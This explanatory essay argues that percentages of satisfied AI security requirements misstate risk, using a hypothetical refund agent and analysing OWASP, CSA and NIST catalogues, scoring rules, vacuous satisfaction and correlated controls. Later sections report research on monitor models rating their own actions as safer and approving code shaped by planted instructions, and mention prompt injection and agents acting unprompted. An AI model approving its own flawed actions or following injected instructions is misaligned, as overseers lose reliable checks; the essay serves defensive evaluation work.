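# Why counting satisfied requirements misrepresents the security and safety of AI systems

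## What a coverage percentage is and where it is used for AI systems

A coverage percentage is the share of requirements on a list that somebody has marked as satisfied for a particular system. In AI security and safety, the list usually comes from a published catalogue, and the percentage appears on product pages, in audit reports and in the questionnaires buyers send to suppliers. Organisations counted requirements this way long before AI, because customers and regulators wanted a short answer on whether a supplier met a standard. Since 2023, several bodies have published catalogues for AI systems, and organisations now count those requirements the same way.

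### The parts of a coverage claim

A retailer might use a language model as a customer-service agent and connect it to software tools that look up orders and send refunds to customers' cards. A dishonest customer might persuade the agent to issue refunds that the retailer doesn't owe. Fidelis Security, a security vendor, describes a similar case in which a support bot should only look up orders but can also issue refunds, because its access token grants more permission than the job needs.

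A *requirement* is a statement in a standard, law or policy that something must be true of a system or its maker. One that fits the refund agent appears in *Orchestration and Agentic Action*, a pre-release draft chapter of a standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. It requires the software that carries out the agent's actions to block privileged or irreversible ones, including financial transfers, until a human has approved them and the system has verified the approval.

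A *control* is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Here the retailer's control is an approval step that holds every refund in a queue until a member of staff releases it. *Evidence* is whatever the retailer can show a reviewer to support its claim about that step, such as a configuration file, a month of logs, or a report from testers who tried to get a refund past the queue. A *mapping* is a table that matches each requirement to the control that supposedly satisfies it. Under the draft chapter, a mapping should treat the policy on which decisions count as high-risk, the gate that blocks the action, and the log of approvals as three controls on one workflow, with separate evidence for each.

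The percentage then comes from a division:

coverage = requirements marked as satisfied ÷ requirements counted as applicable

Suppose the retailer starts from 20 requirements, sets aside two about long-term memory because its agent has none, and marks 15 of the other 18 as satisfied. Its coverage is 15/18, or 83%. KYE Protocol's *CSA AI Controls Matrix (AICM)*, a vendor's page about its own product, gives a figure of the same form, "79% covered", for 11 of 14 requirements. The vendor selected those 14 from a catalogue that then held 243.

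Some coverage percentages compare two standards rather than assess a system. A *crosswalk* matches the requirements of one standard to those of another, and its publisher may summarise the match as a percentage. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* compares the same catalogue of 243 clauses with SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and reports average coverage of 74.4%. Experts scored how well SP 800-53 addresses each clause: 37 clauses fell in the top band, 161 in the next, 43 in the partial band and 2 in the weakest. The comparison is useful to somebody who already follows SP 800-53 and wants to know what AI adds, but it does not mean that a company following SP 800-53 is 74% secure.

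### Two meanings of "covered"

Software testers and compliance teams use the word "coverage" differently. Testers count a requirement as covered once somebody has examined it, whatever the result, while compliance teams count it as covered when somebody says that the system meets it.

Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, spell out the testing sense. They break each requirement into acceptance criteria, statements specific enough for an evaluator to check against a single response. An evaluator puts a prompt or task to the system, keeps the response as evidence, and an expert records a judgment, which they call an attestation: pass, fail or cannot be determined. Coverage is then

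C = (sum of w(a) over the covered criteria) ÷ (sum of w(a) over all applicable criteria)

where w(a) is the weight of criterion a, set by experts according to the consequences of a bad output. A criterion belongs in the top sum if it has at least one attestation of any of the three kinds. With equal weights the formula reduces to a plain count, which Hollek and colleagues identify as the standard definition in software testing. An attested fail therefore raises coverage exactly as much as an attested pass does.

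In their worked example, a public-health chatbot answers a question about taking public transport during a measles outbreak. It neither asks about vaccination status nor addresses airborne transmission, so it fails both criteria in the example record. If those were the only applicable criteria, coverage would be 100% and the pass rate would be zero.

The two senses can also give very different figures for an ordinary system. Suppose the refund agent has ten equally weighted criteria and the evaluators test nine. It passes four and fails four, and the result for the ninth is undetermined. A tester would report 90% coverage, while a compliance team counting only the criteria the system meets would report 40%. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who sees "90% covered" on a slide cannot tell which sense was intended.

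Hollek and colleagues deal with this by reporting coverage and performance side by side without merging them, because a merged figure would hide the fact that a system passed every test it was given while most of the list went untested. They also make the coverage figure falsifiable, since anyone with the evaluation record can recompute it. If nobody can trace a criterion to an attested outcome, the reported figure was too high by that criterion's share of the total weight. Compliance percentages seldom come with a record that allows this check. From here on, "coverage percentage" refers to compliance unless the text specifies testing.

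### From a control that exists to a risk that is low

Readers of a high percentage tend to draw a conclusion about danger. Getting there takes five steps, and each needs its own support.

| Link | What it means for the refund agent | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | The retailer has built an approval queue | A design document or configuration file |
| It is in use | Live refunds pass through the queue | Production logs |
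| It works | Staff stop refunds that nobody owes | Past decisions checked against the orders |
| It works against an adversary | Staff still stop them when someone has crafted the request to deceive | An attack exercise |
| Risk is low | Losses from wrong refunds, by every route, stay within what the retailer accepts | Estimates of attempts, successes and cost, checked against incidents |

A mark in the "satisfied" column normally establishes the first link and, if the reviewer asked for logs, the second. Some marks are based on a real test and establish later links too. But the percentage counts every mark equally, so a reader who has only the total can rely only on the weakest evidence accepted for any of them.

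The later links can fail in ways that checking the earlier ones does not reveal. Staff who see hundreds of refunds a day may approve them all without looking, in which case the queue exists and runs but stops nothing. An attacker may also target the approver. OWASP lists human-agent trust exploitation among its ten risks for AI agents, and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines it in part as abusing trust and authority bias to obtain unsafe approvals.

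The last link depends on quantities that a count of satisfied requirements leaves out, such as the number of attempts and the loss from each success. If fraudsters make 2,000 attempts a month, 1% succeed, and each success costs $80, the retailer loses $1,600 a month. If the retailer then lets the agent refund furniture at $8,000 an item, and the number of attempts and the success rate stay the same, the monthly loss rises to $160,000 while the coverage percentage stays the same.

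The *AI RMF Core* (2023), guidance on AI risk from the US standards agency NIST, has separate items for identifying and documenting risk controls, regularly assessing whether existing controls are effective, and demonstrating that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance. An organisation could complete the first item without having done either of the others.

When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, launched its catalogue of AI controls, its chief executive Jim Reavis said that it enables everyone involved to "measurably reduce risk". Adopting sensible controls may well reduce risk, but counting the controls adopted does not measure the reduction. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, argues that organisations can have policies, inventories and risk assessments and still lack repeatable proof that their controls withstand realistic attacks. Beard works for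 a firm that sells security testing, which is a reason for some caution, but the argument does not depend on who does the testing.

### The catalogues

People who count requirements for AI systems can use several published catalogues. Their publishers wrote them for different purposes, and a coverage percentage suits only some of those purposes.

OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is the closest to a checklist. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, from training data to monitoring, and OWASP intends each to be verifiable, testable and implementable. Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is the baseline for all AI applications, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. OWASP says most production systems should aim for at least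 Level 2, and a customer-facing refund agent clearly belongs there. A percentage of AISVS therefore means little without the level. OWASP also states that the standard is neither a governance framework nor a risk assessment method. The *Preface* to the working draft excludes general application security because an older OWASP standard covers it, so a system could meet all 191 requirements and still be vulnerable to malicious database commands, an attack web developers have known about for decades.

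*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks, from agent goal hijack, where hidden instructions redirect an agent, to rogue agents, which act harmfully outside their intended scope. It presents the list as a shared language and a "north star" for people securing AI agents, and ties most entries to a publicised incident or exploit. It also suggests mitigations, but a risk has no natural point at which it is satisfied, so anyone who announces "10 of 10" has also decided what counts as covering a risk. Vendors do map their products to the list, as Microsoft has done with Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses the list more modestly, to label publicly disclosed agent failures. It treats the ten risks as a searchable index of mechanisms, and explicitly not as a severity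 score or an estimate of real-world risk.

OWASP maintains a separate top ten for applications built on language models and released a new edition in September (OWASP, 2026). Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a backer of the project, described it as the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. Excessive agency, which means giving an agent more power than its task needs, now ranks third. These lists change as incidents accumulate, so a full score from last year may refer to a list that OWASP has since replaced.

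The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is much longer. The current version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and a questionnaire of 320 questions (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The control objectives, which the Alliance also calls controls, are requirements in the terms used here. The Alliance designed the matrix for organisations that build or run AI on cloud infrastructure, so it includes physical security, encryption keys and business continuity as well as protection of the model itself. Organisations can submit a self-assessment to the Alliance's public registry or go on to certification by an outside auditor.

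Bregkou also publishes crosswalks from the matrix to other frameworks and warns that a low percentage can reflect a difference in scope, which applies to other coverage figures too. Only 28% of the matrix's objectives have a full counterpart in AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, yet Bregkou rates the alignment as high. Of the 104 objectives with no counterpart, 97 concern general infrastructure that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards.

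NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is the least suited to counting. First released in January 2023 and now under revision, it is voluntary guidance for organisations that want to make trustworthiness part of how they design, use and evaluate AI. Its four functions (govern, map, measure, manage) divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to the cloud-security architect Jackson. NIST writes that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets organisations select among the categories. Many items also describe continuing work, such as monitoring a system in production, which is never finished. At least one consultancy has still turned the framework into a checklist: DSE's *NIST AI RMF Checklist Generator* tracks the status of each function and exports the result as a spreadsheet.

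### What a count is good for

Counting is still useful because going through a list row by row reliably shows what is missing, and an empty row is often more informative than a full one. The retailer may find that it has an approval step but lacks another control that AISVS requires, a way to stop the agent quickly if it misbehaves. Beard recommends starting with the systems that matter most, mapping them against AISVS, and then prioritizing fixes by their effect on the business.

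Measuring test coverage can also reveal gaps in the tests themselves. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in the output of an agent's tools. The cases cover three of the twelve kinds of deployment surface in the incident registry, and all of them require an attacker, whereas 92 failures in the registry had none. A simple count of surfaces and triggers was enough to show that a developer who ran all 1,054 cases would learn nothing about whether an agent might delete a database unprompted.

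A count can also show progress over time. If the retailer goes from meeting 11 of 18 requirements in March to 15 of 18 in June, with the same list and the same rules for marking a row, its engineers have probably done real work. Hollek and colleagues hold that two coverage figures are comparable only when they share the same declared scope, and the same seems true of compliance counts. Comparing one supplier's 83% with another's 79% is therefore usually meaningless.

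Lists can also set a minimum. A buyer can insist that a product meet every Level 1 requirement of AISVS before considering it further, and a regulator can do the same with the items in a rule. This works best when they check each requirement separately, because an agent that meets 17 of 18 requirements and lacks only the approval step can still send out money unsupervised. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells financial firms that regulatory requirements are minimum baselines and that the risk to customers or to a firm's reputation often calls for further controls.

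## How the definition of "satisfied" and the list of requirements set the percentage

The retailer's 83% depends on how much a control has to do for its requirement to count as satisfied and on which requirements go on the list. Somebody made both choices before examining the refund agent, and changing either one can change the percentage a lot while the system stays the same.

### Where the line for "satisfied" falls

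*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 published frameworks on how well they deal with 193 threats to multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents share memory and hand each other work. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate and indirect treatment, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. The paper defines a framework's coverage as the share of threats on which it scores at least 2. OWASP's top ten for agents has the highest coverage, at 65.3%, but if only scores of 3 counted, its coverage would be 14.5% (28 of the 193 threats).

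Their figures for the four leading frameworks are detailed enough to recalculate coverage under other rules. OWASP ranks first, followed by a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO); ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat framework by two authors at AWS; and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems.

| Framework | A 2 or a 3 counts | A 2 earns half credit | Only a 3 counts |
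|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's top ten for agents | 65.3% | 39.9% | 14.5% |
| CDAO toolkit | 62.2% | 33.4% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 32.6% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 31.3% | 9.8% |

Under the strict rule, the CDAO toolkit falls from 62.2% to 4.7% and MITRE ATLAS rises from fourth place to second. Nguyen and colleagues also publish a composite of average score and coverage, which gives OWASP 0.500. A writer could therefore honestly report 14.5%, 39.9%, 50.0% or 65.3% from the same 193 scores. The lenient figure is reasonable for someone deciding which document to read first, and the strict one is better for an engineer who needs to know what to build. All four figures describe documents, since a score of 3 means that the framework contains a specific mitigation, whether or not anyone has installed it.

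The meaning of "coverage" changes even within the paper. The abstract states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category of threat. That can't be true under the rule that produces 65.3%, because a framework that covers 65.3% of the whole list must cover more than half of at least one category. The abstract may be referring to a different result, that no category reaches an average score of 1.6 across the 16 frameworks.

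The way Nguyen and colleagues produced the list and the scores also limits what the percentages can support. They compiled an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems and used a generative AI model to identify possible attacks on each component, which gave about 1,700 candidate threats. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the candidates, and the final taxonomy organises the risks into 193 main items. The paper describes these as plausible attacks rather than confirmed vulnerabilities. The method is sensible for brainstorming, but it doesn't measure how often each threat occurs or how much damage it does.

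The scores are the weaker part, because neither the method nor the results section states who made the 3,088 judgments (16 frameworks times 193 threats) or how often two people agreed. Agreement matters because 98 of the 126 threats that OWASP "covers" have a score of 2, and careful readers could easily disagree about whether a framework gives a threat indirect coverage (2) or minimal guidance (1). If a second rater lowered 25 of those 98 scores to 1, OWASP's coverage would fall to 52%.

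Reporting rater agreement is a recognised remedy, but it isn't always possible. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) recommends it for any subjective rating, but reports that agreement couldn't be calculated for its own ratings because the individual raters' scores weren't kept. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, sets out a more careful check. Two outside raters who haven't seen the results read 300 of the quotations behind its ratings. They decide whether each quotation concerns the right capability, whether it shows that the mechanism is present, and whether the mechanism is active as shipped. A lenient scorer could mark a requirement "satisfied" after asking only the first of these questions.

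### Partial credit

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a control that checks each action an agent attempts against a written policy before the action runs. Its headline claim is full or partial coverage of 8 of 10 OWASP risks for agents. Its table lists full coverage for one risk (identity and privilege abuse), partial coverage for seven and no coverage for two. The result is 80% if partial coverage counts as covered, 45% if it gets half credit, and 10% if only full coverage counts. Uchibeke founded the company that makes the control, but the table labels every row, so readers can recalculate the percentage themselves.

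The rows marked partial also differ in the evidence cited for them. For excessive agency, Uchibeke cites a limit on calls per minute and a setting that requires approval. In the specification, that setting sends the action to a human, but the reference implementation doesn't do this yet, and companies that want the step have to build it themselves. Some of the partial credit is therefore for a feature the product doesn't have.

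King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, are more explicit about what their count leaves out. They report that their collection of 4,047 recorded agent sessions, built for testing attack detectors, spans 14 of 25 OWASP threat categories, including three with partial coverage. The percentage is therefore 56% if the partially covered categories count, and 44% (11 categories) if they don't. In an appendix, they add that the count shows which categories are present in the collection, not that it covers them exhaustively. The supply-chain category, for instance, includes only one kind of attack, which tampers with the format a tool declares for its inputs.

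The choice of cut-off on a continuous measurement also changes the percentage. King and colleagues tested whether detectors could recognise 12 kinds of attack from three views of the evidence, which makes 36 combinations. They measured each with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious session above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. A combination gets a mark if its average AUROC reaches 0.75, and 30 of the 36 do. A cut-off of 0.70 would give 32 marks and a cut-off of 0.80 would give 26, so the share ranges from 72% to 89% on the same measurements. King and colleagues publish the marks at all three cut-offs, which few compliance reports do.

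Averaging scores doesn't remove the problem. Open Security Architecture reports an average of 74.4% for the AI Controls Matrix against SP 800-53, but the same scores could equally be reported as 15% (clauses in the "full" band), 81% ("full" or "substantial") or 99% (at least "partial"). "Full" begins at a score of 85%, so a clause in that band can still have a gap. Some of the written rationales also don't fit their clauses. The one for AI sandboxing is about penetration testing and red teaming, and the one for source code management is about monitoring a running model. If the scores follow the rationales, some of them measure the wrong requirement, and the average doesn't show this.

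Stating the scoring rule helps readers interpret the results, even when the rule is generous. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for accountability in language-model applications, compares published works using a stated rubric. A work gets a "yes" if it has a dedicated section, table or framework element on a criterion, and a "partial" if it only discusses the criterion in prose. Readers can see from this that a "yes" depends largely on how a document is laid out. The paper also discloses that a single rater did the scoring.

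*The CASE Framework* (2026) defines partial credit for companies that run agents. A group of controls earns 0.25 once a quarter of its mechanisms are in place on "at least some production agents", with documentary evidence. In a company with 200 agents, having them on two could be enough. To compensate, assessors first list the agents in scope, and two assessors score independently.

### Changing the list

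An organization can adjust the total number of requirements as easily as the number it counts as satisfied. The retailer has satisfied 15 of 18 requirements. Suppose the three unmet requirements are vetting the payment provider's software tool, having a switch that stops the agent quickly, and testing that switch regularly. The retailer could do the following without changing the agent.

| Step | Satisfied ÷ applicable | Coverage |
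|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 ÷ 18 | 83% |
| Declare the payment tool outside the system, so that vetting it becomes "not applicable" | 15 ÷ 17 | 88% |
| Split the satisfied logging requirement into three: prompts, tool calls and approvals | 17 ÷ 19 | 89% |
| Merge the two requirements about the stop switch into one | 17 ÷ 18 | 94% |
| Accept the merged requirement because an engineer could revoke the agent's access by hand | 18 ÷ 18 | 100% |

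The list even ends up at its original length. Nobody has vetted the payment tool, and the agent still has no stop switch.

Someone could defend each step on its own. Splitting the logging requirement may be good practice, since separate records need separate evidence. Exclusions are often right too. For example, the two requirements about long-term memory don't apply to an agent that has none to poison. Excluding the payment tool is different. It changes who is responsible for the danger, but the danger remains because the money still leaves through that tool wherever the retailer draws the boundary.

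Dividing a category into more items gives it more weight in the percentage, though the percentage doesn't show this. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, injection (planting instructions that the agent then follows) has 7 items, while non-determinism (an agent behaving differently on the same input) has 34. A framework that dealt perfectly with every injection threat and nothing else would score 3.6%, while one that dealt perfectly with only non-determinism would score 17.6%. Nothing in the paper suggests that non-determinism is five times as dangerous. The catch-all item "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks" also counts as much as any other item, although it would be hard for any document to address directly. It is one of the five items that no framework covers at all.

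The percentage also depends on which list is used. The attacks collected by King and colleagues fully represent 6 of the 10 categories (60%) in OWASP's list for language-model applications, but only 5 of the 15 (33%) in its list of agentic threats. A list's label can also be inexact. Uchibeke's ten rows don't exactly match OWASP's published ten for agents, because they omit human-agent trust exploitation and include excessive agency, which comes from the language-model list. A supplier can also choose which edition of a list to count against.

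Authors can properly exclude items from the total if they disclose the exclusion. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, reviewed 30 documents on employees' use of personal AI accounts at work. They report that 14 of 24 studies, or 58%, examine data exposure. They left out the other six documents because those are frameworks and standards rather than studies of risk. They state both totals and the reason, so a reader who disagrees can calculate the percentage from all 30 documents, which is 47%.

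### Requirements met because nothing happened

Many requirements are conditional. Suppose the retailer must have a human approve every refund over $500, and in June no customer asks for more than $400. The June logs contain no unapproved refund over $500, so the requirement is met. It would also have been met if the approval step had been broken all month, or had never existed.

A requirement of the form "if A, then B" is violated only when A happens and B doesn't, so it is satisfied if A never happens. Software engineers encountered this problem long before AI agents. *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing* (Whalen, Rajan and colleagues, 2006) gives an example from the software that guides an airliner's pitch and roll. If the flight director's steering cues are off, they must appear when the autopilot is engaged. A tester would naturally turn the cues off, engage the autopilot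 and look for the cues. But a test that never engages the autopilot also satisfies the requirement, and it shows almost nothing about whether the software is correct.

Specialists in formal verification call this vacuity. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) illustrates the general case with a rule that every request must receive an acknowledgement within a set time. If no request ever comes, the rule holds whatever response it requires. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes a report by Beer and colleagues from IBM that, in hardware verification, typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first runs. Each time, this pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. The 20% figure doesn't carry over to AI compliance, where nobody seems to have measured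 the rate, but conditional rules are common there too.

Staats, Whalen and colleagues, in a follow-up also titled *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, measured how much the definition matters. They took four avionics systems, made 600 faulty versions of each by inserting a single error, and generated test suites that met three definitions of coverage as fully as possible:

- Requirements coverage needs one test per requirement in which the requirement holds, for whatever reason.
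- Antecedent coverage also needs the "if" part to come true.
- Unique first cause coverage needs tests showing that each individual condition in the requirement can affect the outcome.

On one system, suites that met the first definition caught 17.1% of the faulty versions, compared with 59.0% for the second definition and 85.2% for the third. Random tests of about the same total length as the first suites caught 49.8%, so on that system satisfying every requirement under the first definition worked much worse than testing at random. The gaps varied between systems. On another system the three figures were 77.8%, 78.6% and 88.0%, and on a third, suites that met either of the first two definitions caught nothing. The tests came from an automatic generator that tends to pick the shortest test that qualifies, which probably made the weakest definition look worse than it would with human testers.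 Staats and colleagues describe such suites as able to "cheat" a criterion by meeting it in an uninteresting way. A company that collects the easiest acceptable evidence for each row of a questionnaire is doing much the same thing.

Murugesan, Whalen and colleagues describe a stricter measure, checked coverage, which counts a line of code only if running it contributes to a result that the test checks. By the same standard, the retailer would count the approval step only if somebody compares the approvals with the orders.

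Suppose the conditions behind 4 of the retailer's 15 satisfied requirements never arose. Then the retailer has evidence that it satisfies 11 of 18 requirements, or 61%, with four untested and three unmet. Moving the four to "not applicable" would give 11 of 14, or 79%, which is also misleading because those conditions could still arise. For example, a fraudster may ask for $600 in July. Reporting how many times each condition arose avoids both errors.

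### Controls that work some of the time

A tick also doesn't show how well a control works. Suppose two retailers each install a filter to catch messages that try to manipulate the agent, and each marks the requirement as satisfied. One filter stops 70% of attacks and the other stops 99%, so in 1,000 attempts, 300 get past the first and 10 get past the second. If each successful attack leads to a wrongful refund of $80, the first retailer loses $24,000 and the second loses $800.

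Attackers can also try again. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who makes ten has a 97% chance of getting at least one past the first filter and about a 10% chance of getting one past the second. Real attackers learn from each failure, so the true chances may well be higher.

Differences of this size occur in practice. Nguyen and colleagues cite Microsoft research on a technique that interleaves special characters with outside text so that a model can tell that text apart from its instructions. In the experiments, the technique cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%.

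How well a control works can depend on its settings. Uchibeke ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, which had a permissive policy, they succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts, and the authorisation check blocked only 5 of the 586 transfers that reached it. At the hardest level, where the same kind of check had no permitted capabilities and a limit of $0, none of 879 attempts got through. Participants chose their own level, so this wasn't a controlled trial, and a $0 limit would also stop honest customers. But a mapping that records only "pre-action authorisation in place" would score both levels the same.

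A control may also work well but not apply where the harm happens. Bello and Hastings distinguish nominal coverage, the share of risks a framework addresses on paper, from enforceable coverage, the share an organisation can act on. Most AI frameworks are written as if the organisation owns the AI accounts. In 2026 an employee of a community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unapproved AI application. The bank's rules for its own accounts couldn't have stopped this.

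They calculate the enforceable share as

enforceable coverage = α × nominal coverage, with α = 0.25

and get about 23%, which implies nominal coverage of about 92%. The drop is striking, but the 0.25 is an assumption, and the nominal figure comes from the authors' own assessment. When they vary α from 0.15 to 0.40, the enforceable share runs from 14% to 37%. They also explain that a nominal measure would have shown high coverage and contradicted the paper's premise, which is a poor reason to prefer a measure. The distinction is sound all the same, and a reviewer can apply it without the number by asking which accounts, devices and agents a control reaches.

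The model then restores enforceability as the organisation adds technical controls, which it measures by counting how many of seven control families are active. At the second of its five maturity levels, one family consists only of "limited scanning" but still counts as a full seventh.

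## Overlapping requirements and controls that fail together

A coverage percentage counts each satisfied requirement as a separate protection, which it often isn't. Several requirements may address the same risk, so the percentage can count one improvement several times. Several controls may also fail for the same reason, so three of them can protect little better than one.

### Ten requirements, four risks

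Here are ten of the retailer's 15 satisfied requirements, grouped by the risk they address.

| Risk | Satisfied requirements that address it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issues a refund nobody owes | Approval step; written policy on which refunds need approval; check against the order; cap on refund size; filter for manipulative messages | 5 |
| The agent leaks customer data | Filter for manipulative messages; access only to the current customer's order; masking of card numbers | 3 |
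| Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Log of tool calls; log of approvals | 2 |
| Someone misuses a staff account | Two-step login | 1 |

The last column adds up to 11 because the message filter appears twice. But the ten requirements address only four distinct risks. Let A₁ be the set of risks that requirement 1 addresses, and so on up to A₁₀, and let |A| be the number of risks in a set. Then

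|A₁| + |A₂| + … + |A₁₀| = 11, but |A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ A₁₀| = 4

where ∪ stands for the union, which counts each risk once however many sets contain it. The sum exceeds the size of the union whenever two requirements share a risk.

Counting requirements this way affects which work looks worthwhile. When the retailer built its approval queue, it satisfied four of the ten requirements at once: the step, the policy, the check and the log of approvals. That project raised coverage by 22 percentage points, because 18 requirements apply. Vetting the payment provider's software tool, which the retailer still hasn't done, would raise it by less than 6 points, even though none of the ten requirements deals with a tampered tool. A manager who has to show a better percentage by June has a reason to pick the projects that satisfy the most requirements.

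Separate rows for the policy, the approval step and the log are still useful for finding gaps, but they are misleading when someone treats their total as a measure of safety.

Statisticians who build country rankings call this double counting. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) explains that if two perfectly correlated indicators have weights w₁ and w₂, the one thing they both measure has a weight of w₁ + w₂. By the same arithmetic, wrongful refunds account for at least 5/18, or 28%, of the retailer's percentage, although nobody chose to give them that weight.

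A common remedy is to drop one of the correlated indicators or give it less weight, but the OECD warns against doing this based on correlation alone. In 2003, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet the two could still reflect different aspects of how firms adopt technology. The same applies to AI controls. Companies that write policies may also tend to keep logs because careful companies do both, but that wouldn't make a policy and a log interchangeable. Someone has to read the requirements to decide whether they cover the same thing.

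NIST's *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024) offers a way to record the decision. Its set-based method classes one item as a subset of, a superset of, equal to, intersecting with, or unrelated to another. For example, NIST classes "manage and protect physical access to assets" as a superset of "manage physical access to data and devices", so an organisation that does the wider task also satisfies the narrower row. An ordinary crosswalk records only that two items are related, which isn't enough to find such duplicates. NIST also allows for mapping a document to itself, which a company would need to do before adding up its own rows.

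Counting distinct risks removes the double counting but solves few of the other problems. A risk with one weak control still counts as addressed, and a supplier can split or merge risks as easily as requirements.

### Three controls, one cause

A common-cause failure happens when one event defeats several controls at once. In their reliability engineering teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen explain that such events can cancel the benefit of spare controls. They credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on methods for analysing these failures.

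Suppose the retailer has three controls against wrongful refunds, and each misses 10% of fraudulent requests. If the controls fail independently, a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the others miss the same request. All three then miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of fraudulent requests.

The beta-factor model drops the assumption of independence. The engineer K. N. Fleming proposed it in 1975 for redundant safety systems, and Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues (1989), in *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, later set out procedures for the US nuclear regulator. In its simplest form,

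P = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

where

- P is the probability that all the controls fail on the same request;
- n is the number of controls, here 3;
- q is the probability that any one control fails, here 0.1;
- β (beta) is the share of a control's failures that come from a cause common to all the controls, here 0.2.

The term βq is the chance that the common cause occurs, and the other term is the chance that every control fails separately. With these numbers, P = 0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)³ = 0.0205, or about 2%, which is about 20 times the figure for independent controls.

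| Number of controls | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

With β at 0.2, adding a fourth control barely reduces P. P can't fall below βq, or 2%, however many controls the retailer adds, unless it deals with the common cause. At 2,000 fraudulent attempts a month and $80 a refund, three controls would let through about $160 in refunds a month if they were independent, but about $3,300 with β at 0.2. Each added control can still satisfy another requirement, so coverage may keep rising after protection has stopped improving.

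The value 0.2 is an illustration, and real values are hard to obtain. Under the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, experts estimate β from their answers to a checklist about design and operation, so the correction may itself depend on a checklist. The model is also crude, because it assumes that a cause defeats either one control or all of them. More elaborate models include causes that defeat some of the controls, such as two out of three.

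### Why AI safeguards share causes of failure

The retailer might use one language model to run the agent, screen incoming messages and review proposed refunds. Those uses could fill three rows in a mapping, but a deceptive request that fools the model in one role may well fool it in the other two. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) raises the concern that a guardrail which overlaps with the model it monitors can share its failures, and calls for ways to measure that dependence.

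A model can be a worse monitor of its own actions than of somebody else's. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions, varying whether the conversation presented an action as the model's own earlier output. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In a coding test, the ratings separated working from faulty code almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.99) when the model saw the code in a fresh conversation, but less well (0.89) when it rated the code in the same reply that produced it. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code influenced by planted instructions.

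The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated and often weak or absent for prepared examples. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples, so they may overestimate how well the monitors work in use. Merely telling a model that it wrote something didn't produce the bias, and putting the action in a new conversation avoided much of it, so a company can easily fix that part of the problem.

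Different models often make the same mistakes, so using a different model for each control does not ensure that the controls fail independently. The models may have learned from much of the same text, gone through similar training afterwards, and received the same instructions from the company using them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

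*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. Upgrading an agent and its monitor together could therefore make them more likely to make the same mistakes.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Several research groups have measured the loss for panels of language models that act as judges, for example by voting on which of two answers is better. They use the formula

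effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors reveal nothing about another's, and the panel is worth all n judges. At a correlation of 1 the judges err on exactly the same cases and the panel is worth one.

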